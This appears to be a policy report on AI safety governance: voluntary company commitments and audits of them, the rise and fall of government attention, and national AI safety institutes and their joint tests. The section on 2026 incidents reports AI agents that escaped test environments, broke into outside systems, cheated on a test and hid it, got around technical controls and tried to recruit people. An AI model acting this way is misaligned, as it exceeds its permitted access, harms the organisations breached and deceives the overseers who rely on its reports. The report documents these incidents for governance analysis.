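The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for following it up. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

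OpenAI has to do little to meet the deadline for a team because it already has large safety teams, but xAI, which had almost no safety staff in March, has to do more. The wording on boards is looser. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

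### Did companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

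The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but these companies also train frontier models, so the commitments fit their business better. They also have the resources to publish more.

The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, and excluded leaks and press reports. This matters most for weight security, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details private would score nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 11 may have had good security and sensible reasons for not describing it, but note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

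Companies could also score points without doing anything new. All 16 satisfied the indicator on joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that produced them and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

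OpenAI's first place shows how much a company's disclosures can differ from its conduct. In 2024, the last year the study covers, OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It still received the point for advancing safety research because it had published some. It did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76 per cent. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, since the answers were yes or no and the average was near one half. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. A company can claim to have kept a promise if two specialists with the same documents often cannot agree whether it did.

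The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese companies that the paper names as signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

Counting published documents gives each one equal credit, whatever it contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the 12 existing frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers accept that the benchmark is demanding for a young field. But a company that copied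 the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not only due to criteria that nobody knows how to meet. Like a count, the study assesses only documents, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework, or score badly and be careful in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to cover more of what companies do. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats.

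The experts did consider conduct, and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), but the company still led in five of the six areas. A panel can consider conduct only after somebody has revealed it, whereas it can read a published policy at any time. The institute also campaigns and organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but outside experts do the grading.

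### Do voluntary commitments change behaviour?

The Seoul commitments are some of the better evidence that voluntary commitments change what companies do. Of the 12 published safety frameworks, those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came before the summit and would probably have existed anyway. The other nine came afterwards, from companies including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that more than half of the 12 appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. A public promise with a date seems to have led several large companies to write down rules they had not written before, but this does not show whether their models became safer.

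Amodei believes that companies copy one another's good practices because they compete for staff, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in the theory because it justifies building frontier models to set an example. But events since September fit the theory reasonably well. OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors two months after Anthropic had promised to, though it also had other reasons, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and the outside auditing it had promised in the accord.

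This kind of pressure works best on practices that recruits and customers can see and that rivals can adopt without giving up much. Anthropic chose 14 days although its chief executive recommended at least 60, which suggests that the pressure is much weaker when a practice takes up a company's time.

Voluntary commitments can also serve as drafts for later law. Companies try out a rule, officials learn what is practical, and legislators have wording to start from. California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for violating the frameworks they must now publish. The EU's code of practice also calls for a framework from its signatories. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

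But vague commitments are hard to enforce as law. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks qualify important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They also found that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write them so vaguely that it cannot break them. To prevent this, regulators would have to set minimum content for the rules, as the EU's code does in part.

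Without a law, a company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment, and only if somebody finds out. On the day OpenAI's president signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Journalists uncovered this, not anyone responsible for checking the company's earlier promises. The accord's auditors might do better, but each company will hire its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter requirements, but accountancy has had the same problem with auditors who depend on their clients for fees.

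Companies can also withdraw from voluntary commitments. According to TIC's en la Web, safety grades have been falling because companies have abandoned commitments they once used to win trust. A commitment that a company can drop gives the least protection when a competitor is about to overtake the company, which is the situation the commitment was meant for.

The most serious political objection is that voluntary promises give governments an excuse not to legislate. When he signed the accord, Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The signatories left room for later laws, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks,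 a Trump adviser, was already treating the accord as a success. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning that race.

Voluntary commitments do not always prevent binding rules. Biden issued his executive order three months after companies made the first White House commitments, and California passed its law while both those and the Seoul commitments were in place. But in each case, the politicians in charge already wanted binding rules. Officials who do not want them can cite existing commitments as a reason not to regulate when the next incident occurs.

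## How government attention to AI safety rose, turned and rose again

Politicians will not write binding rules for a problem they haven't noticed. Government attention is the time and public effort that politicians and officials spend on a subject, in hearings, questions to ministers, letters, speeches and bills. It differs from capacity, which is the staff and money a government has for the work, and from authority, which is its legal power to make companies act. Britain, for example, has more capacity than authority. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes Britain's AI Security Institute as an internationally recognised centre for testing models. But the report also lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to examine a model before release or halt its deployment.

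Two ideas from political science may help explain how attention rises and falls. A focusing event is a sudden, usually harmful event that makes the public and officials notice a problem at the same time, as an oil spill does for pollution at sea. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a slower pattern, the issue-attention cycle. At first, few people notice the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, until people realise what they would have to give up to do so. Interest then declines, and attention settles below its peak but usually above where it started.

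Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, they compared the years before and after the peak and found that activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. In the years after a burst of concern, governments typically replaced and reorganised the bodies they had created rather than forgetting about them.

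### What the counts measure

Most of the figures on government attention to AI come from a yearly survey by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The latest edition is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most recent count of mentions of AI in legislatures is older and comes from the institute's *Policy and Governance*. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), updated monthly, tracks inquiries, resolutions and similar activity in national parliaments.

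| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 | Every mention counts, whatever its subject |
| AI laws passed in G20 countries | None in 2016 | 11 in 2025 | A major law counts the same as a minor one |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 | Only laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" count |
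| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 | Witnesses may discuss any aspect of AI |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 | The number does not reveal whether rules became stricter |
| Countries with parliamentary action on AI | No comparable figure | 68 by May 2026 | A policy discussion is enough to qualify |

None of these measures separates attention to severe risks from attention to AI in general. Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses into twelve subjects but has no category for catastrophic risk or loss of control. The largest categories are general AI governance (113 witnesses since 2017) and national security and defence (74). Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict computing, counts as an AI law just as California's transparency law for frontier developers does. Nearly half of the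 58 federal AI regulations in 2025 came from the president's office, while federal policy was moving towards deregulation.

Although new offices are harder to count, they are easier to interpret because a government has to decide what each one is for. On 20 July 2026, Britain appointed Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior technology minister, to the new post of Minister for Artificial Intelligence, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. The minister has the right to attend Cabinet, but the post's responsibilities include data infrastructure and AI investment zones as well as policy on risk.

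### 2023: a product and two meetings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had tens of millions of users within months. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. He suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Their joint statement covered risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

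No disaster had preceded either meeting. ChatGPT was a focusing event only in a loose sense, since it was a popular product and most of the harm that worried politicians had not yet happened. Much of the attention also went to subjects other than safety. The senators asked Altman about elections, jobs and musicians' rights, and the sevenfold rise in congressional witnesses that year includes witnesses on all such subjects.

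### 2025: growth, competition and security

The American and British governments changed their emphasis in early 2025. President Trump's executive orders made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, the British government began with its plan for "a new era of prosperity and wealth creation". It then argued that this plan depended on dealing with the risks, and gave national security as the first reason to do so.

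Governments remained interested in AI, however. Congress heard from 102 witnesses in 2025, about a fifth fewer than in 2023 but more than five times as many as in 2022. The change of emphasis also did not happen everywhere. The US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in July, the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August, and California passed its transparency law in September.

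Severe AI risks received less government attention than AI in general. Britain's 2025 National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, called AI a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that develops gradually. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Replying for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said the government kept all the risks under review.

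### 2026: agents outside their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an investigation in August, and its president, Chris Painter, later gave the main figures to a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

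OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations during exercises run with Irregular, an outside tester. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a sealed environment, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

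The incidents at Anthropic dated back to April but had no political effect until the company announced them at the end of July. An incident can focus attention only if somebody detects it and makes it public. Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing that policymakers do not know how many incidents with AI agents go unreported.

### The political response

British and American politicians asked most of their questions in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

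Three days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself in which agents had got around technical controls and, in some cases, tried to persuade real people to act for them. He pointed out that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. This is more reassuring about the technology than about the developers, who had not followed that practice. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards, so compliance had not protected them.

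The statement announced no new duties for AI companies. In October the government went somewhat further. It said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill, including protection against loss of control, and look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Eight months earlier it had not committed even to listing loss of control in the risk register, so its attention had clearly shifted. But exploring changes to the law gave it no new enforcement powers.

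Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September to demand records. He cited recent New York Times reporting and asked whether OpenAI had restricted the independent investigation (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry the next day (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Both senators had questioned Altman in 2023. The break-in gave them a new argument for a bill they had introduced together in 2025, which would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy information before deployment.

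On 30 September, Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that negligence and consumer protection laws might already apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is difficult to establish when an AI agent chose the action.

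California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

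Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could also count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. But the orders Bonta wants are a more serious threat, because they would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

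### Why attention rose

The incidents best explain the timing of the second rise, and nearly all the letters, questions and lawsuits of autumn 2026 refer to them. But they cannot explain 2023, and they only partly explain 2026, because British politicians were already becoming more concerned in the spring. In May an MP cited scientists' warnings that AI could pose risks comparable to nuclear weapons, according to Westminster Brief. The House of Lords debated AI and national security on 16 June, and the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) includes a letter dated 25 June about frontier models. Narayan was promoted the day before OpenAI's disclosure.

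Evidence of growing capability preceded both rises. Before the first, politicians could try ChatGPT for themselves. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests showing that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or about fivefold a year. But capability was also growing throughout 2025, when the American and British governments were talking mainly about economic growth. Growing capability may be necessary for attention to severe risks, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

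Expert advocacy has a similar weakness as an explanation, because experts kept issuing warnings throughout. The pause letter of March 2023 came before the Senate hearing and Sunak's meeting, and may have contributed to both. The one-sentence statement on extinction came after them, and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 changed little. Warnings seem to matter more when politicians already have another reason to listen. For example, Hawley used recent warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry into the break-in, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

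Company lobbying is the hardest explanation to test because much of it happens in private. Industry supplied 28 per cent of witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress of 2021 and 2022 and 27 per cent in the next, so the surge in attention in 2023 did not come from inviting proportionally more companies. Industry's share rose to 37 per cent in 2025, when the emphasis moved to growth. This is consistent with companies having helped cause that shift, but politicians already interested in growth would also have invited more of them. Nor do all companies lobby for less attention to risk; Altman, for example, asked for licensing. Onwurah's letter objected to a different kind of influence. She called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic and meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds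 research.

National security better explains which risks governments still took seriously after the shift in 2025 than when their attention rose. A government that wanted to promote AI could still worry about hackers and hostile states, so officials kept working on cyber capabilities, the subject of the tests that went wrong in July. The break-in then linked security to loss of control, a risk many politicians had considered speculative.

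### How well the cycle fits

Downs's cycle describes the first two phases fairly well. Governments were alarmed in 2023, then retreated once they considered the drawbacks of acting. They worried most about losing ground to competitors, especially China. However, both countries also changed governments between the two phases, and the new leaders might have changed course even if nobody had tired of the subject.

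The second rise fits Peters and Hogwood's version more easily. They found a similar pattern in natural resources policy, where organisational activity was high in the 1930s, fell in the 1950s and reached a new peak in the 1970s. They also argued that a problem is easier to raise a second time, because government has already accepted it as a proper concern and an organisation exists to promote it. Britain had such an organisation in 2026, and its tests gave ministers evidence before the July incidents. But Peters and Hogwood measured change by the decade, and three years is a short time for identifying a cycle.

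At the September hearing, senators were already arguing again about the drawbacks of a pause. Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned that if the United States paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents run free.

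## What an AI safety institute is, and how the institutes work together

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without the power to compel developers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened one three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the safety institute may be the first institution for governing AI that several governments adopted in a similar form.

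The British, American and Japanese institutes have been called the "first wave". All three were part of government, relied on technical expertise, and had a clear brief to work on the safety of advanced AI. They had no power to regulate, and none was responsible for all of its government's work on AI.

### Institutes, regulators, standards bodies and funders

An institute's main work is testing. Araujo and colleagues sort the rest into research, standards and cooperation. Researchers develop better tests and study how to make models safer. Work on standards includes writing guidance for companies, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on preventing the misuse of models. Cooperation means sharing information with companies, academics and other governments. These jobs support one another, since a reliable test can become the basis for guidance, and governments that use the same test can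 compare results.

Institutes can ask companies to act but, unlike regulators, can't order them to or punish them for refusing. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, the EU AI Office was the only one of the early bodies with regulatory authority. It also does the work of an institute, evaluating models and representing the EU among the institutes. Araujo and colleagues think the others benefited from having no regulatory powers, because they could stay small and avoid political fights. A body that fines companies needs procedures for hearings and appeals, which take time.

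A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, runs a formal process in which many parties agree on a text. AI safety institutes may supply test methods for that process without controlling it. In Britain, for example, the Alan Turing Institute's AI Standards Hub led the work on standards. A country can also write safety standards without a safety institute. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published guidance on testing the output of generative AI. The guidance told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but required no specific measures against them.

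Institutes pay for some outside research. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced a fund of about £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under human control. Unlike a research funder, an institute also needs enough expertise of its own to test a model or judge somebody else's test.

### Institutes outside Britain and the United States

The definition is harder to apply elsewhere, because several governments gave the title to one or more existing organisations. None of the seven bodies below can force a developer to hand over a model or to stop a release.

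| Body | Host | Money and staff | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | IPA, a government technology agency | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion; 31 staff, some shared with other agencies | So far, mostly national laboratories and contractors |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | $37 million for the centre in 2022, before it became an institute | University researchers |
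| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | Mainly its own staff |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | The federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Academics and the National Research Council |
| France's INESIA | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No separate legal body | Four existing public organisations |
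| IndiaAI Safety Institute | The electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) for the mission's whole safety programme | Universities and other partners |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No single host | No published budget | Its member universities, laboratories and think tanks |

Japan's institute has a government host but did little testing in its first two years. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), found that it lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so produced only guides for companies. The institute had published a dataset and a testing tool under its own name, but the National Institute of Informatics made the dataset and contractors including NEC made the tool. The institute did not check models for hidden backdoors or attempts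 to steer users' political views.

This was partly by design. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the institute had said it would not do research and development, and they expected it to rely on tests from abroad. The government has since changed course. Its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, up from ¥380 million the year before, for work including a dedicated system for testing frontier models. The prime minister asked for an institute of 200 people, to match Britain's, but the Cabinet Office's timetable is for 60 staff during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

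The institute's structure may slow this growth. Japan AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations that take part in its work. That gives the institute contacts across government, but it also gives many departments a say in what its few dozen staff should do first. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains that the institute issues neither fines nor approvals, so it would still have no power over companies after expanding.

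South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state laboratory, but it has its own director and researchers. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis. Singapore's institute is a university centre that took on the role in addition to its existing one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the centre's remit is wider than safety, so it has to balance safety against aims such as innovation and AI adoption.

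Canada's institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American one, resembles a research funder because academics do much of its work. France relied even more on existing organisations. Its institute, INESIA, founded in January 2025, coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, a computing research institute, a measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. This approach lets a country with good laboratories start quickly, but INESIA depends on four organisations that also have other priorities.

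India announced a "hub and spoke" institute the same month, in which a central office gives projects to universities and other partners. Araujo and colleagues had predicted that developing countries might prefer institutes that also work on the benefits of AI. They noted that people in India who accepted the importance of safety were more concerned with AI's effects on health, education and farming. India's institute fits the definition if its partners test advanced models. A project such as removing bias from a hospital's software would be useful but would not meet that condition.

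China's association fits the model of an AI safety institute least well. It appeared in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do technical work on frontier models, while the association mostly coordinates them and represents them abroad. It has closer official connections than the Chinese AI Safety Network, a separate body that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024 as having little government involvement, though it is unclear whether the association can speak for the Chinese government.

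Japan's Cabinet Office groups foreign AI safety bodies by strategy. Britain and the United States built the ability within government to test models, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source tools and researchers outside government. The Cabinet Office puts France with the EU, although France's institute, INESIA, does not enforce the EU's law. The grouping is useful because it separates institutes that can examine a new model themselves from those that have to find someone who can.

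### Can an institute without powers reduce risk?

The case for an institute without legal powers depends on four conditions: developers let it examine a model early, its staff are good enough to find a danger, the developer or the government acts on what they find, and people believe the result because the institute has nothing to sell. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 40% of the time.

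Britain provides the best evidence that developers will grant access. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) says AISI's testing before release gave it a level of access that no other independent body had achieved. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government helps, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face legislation instead. That threat works only while companies believe the government might legislate.

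An institute can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with the developer. In October 2026 there were reports that the White House had restricted Britain's access to new American models. Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the country would keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, treat AISI's dependence on such access as a weakness in its whole way of working. A British law on access would only partly help, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could bar them from selling a model they had not shared, but it could not easily overrule an American government that told them not to share it.

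The quality of access matters too, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A tester who gets only three days with a model, and only with its safeguards on, may learn very little about what it could do for someone who had removed them. Agreements vary a great deal in the access they give. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing information, developing tests and discussing future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention testing models before release, which the governing party wanted developers to commission from the institute.

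Britain and Japan had very different results in hiring. Britain's AISI had more than 200 staff by September 2025, including about 90 specialists, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google. It paid less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The American institute also recruited well at first. Its early staff included Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a start-up culture and a sense of mission at the early institutes, which may explain why people accepted the lower pay.

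Japan's institute had 31 staff in April 2026, some of them on loan from other agencies. The governing party wanted the institute to be free to pay more than civil service salaries, and the government was arranging for ministries to lend it 13 officials for one or two years. Officials on loan can handle budgets and foreign partners, but many will leave just as they have learned the subject. Even a well-staffed institute may fall behind, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that there is already a gap in ability between evaluators and the models they evaluate.

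Evidence is mixed on whether the institutes' findings change what developers do. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A developer has good reason to fix a flaw that a friendly tester reports in private, but delaying a profitable launch is a much larger request. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks only after OpenAI had released the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and the company assess a model differently.

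An institute's findings can also have an effect through policy, if they reach someone with authority. Japan plans for its institute to give technical help with investigations under the country's AI law. This would let the institute influence decisions about companies without making them itself.

Independence is the hardest condition to check, because the people who understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Akiko Murakami has run Japan's institute since 2024 while remaining an executive at the insurance group Sompo, which buys AI rather than developing it but still has a commercial interest in how companies use it. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic. Acoba, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion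 that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the role (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

None of these cases shows that anyone softened a test result, but a tester who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. A long ban on joining developers after leaving an institute would reduce that risk, but it would also discourage the specialists institutes most need, who already accept lower pay to work there. Publishing test methods and results would have fewer drawbacks and would let outsiders look for signs of favouritism.

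An institute also has to be independent of ministers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes in AISI's remit within 15 months. A minister who can redirect an institute can also steer it away from a politically awkward risk, even if no developer is involved.

Some supporters think legal powers would make the institute less independent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Engineers may speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer. But this is an objection to the institute itself having the power to punish, so a law could still require developers to provide access and have another body enforce it.

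An institute can also reduce risk indirectly, by improving other people's tests. Non-profit organisations abroad already use AISI's evaluation tools. Improving tests does not require early access to models, so a small institute in a country without frontier developers can do it. The effect is harder to measure, and it depends on companies and evaluators choosing to use better methods.

### The International Network

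The institutes started to organise themselves at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement in favour of cooperation. They promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* observed, did not define specific goals. Technical experts from the members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

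The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not get their own seats, and Kenya joined without having signed. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member and proposes an institute for the whole continent to test models developed in Africa and study risks specific to the region.

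A country can join the network without having an institute. Kenya joined without a dedicated one, while India has an institute but is not a member. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after the network's founding meeting. By May 2026 the institute was developed enough for UK AISI to sign an agreement with it on sharing research and good practice in evaluation.

The mix of members makes it harder to share information. Araujo and colleagues asked in 2024 how institutes would share knowledge about a model when one only does research and another is part of a regulator. A developer might tell AISI in confidence about a weakness in its model but would not want AISI to tell the EU AI Office, which can fine the developer. One proposal was an inner circle of members that share most information and accept limits on their role, and outer circles with less access and more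 freedom.

Araujo and colleagues also worried that ten institutes running the same general tests would soon learn little from each extra test. They suggested that countries specialise. Japan might study the control of computing power, given its role in making semiconductors, while Britain and Canada concentrated on research. In practice the members have divided the work mainly by language and topic.

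### Joint tests

The Network presented its first joint test at the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download the model's weights, so each institute could run it without special access. The testers examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They were mainly comparing methods, and they found that small differences in how a tester sets up a model can change its score.

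Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability varied too. An institute that checked only English answers with an AI judge could therefore miss failures that affect most of the world's users.

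A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants again concentrated on method, because there was little experience of testing agents. One lesson was that testers should read the record of what an agent did as well as check whether it finished the task. An agent may fail harmlessly because it got stuck, or succeed by doing something the tester would have forbidden.

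These exercises are good evidence that institutes can work together, but weaker evidence that they reduce severe risks. The exercises mostly used models and benchmarks that were already public. Access to unreleased models still depends on each institute's own relations with developers, which joining the Network does not provide.

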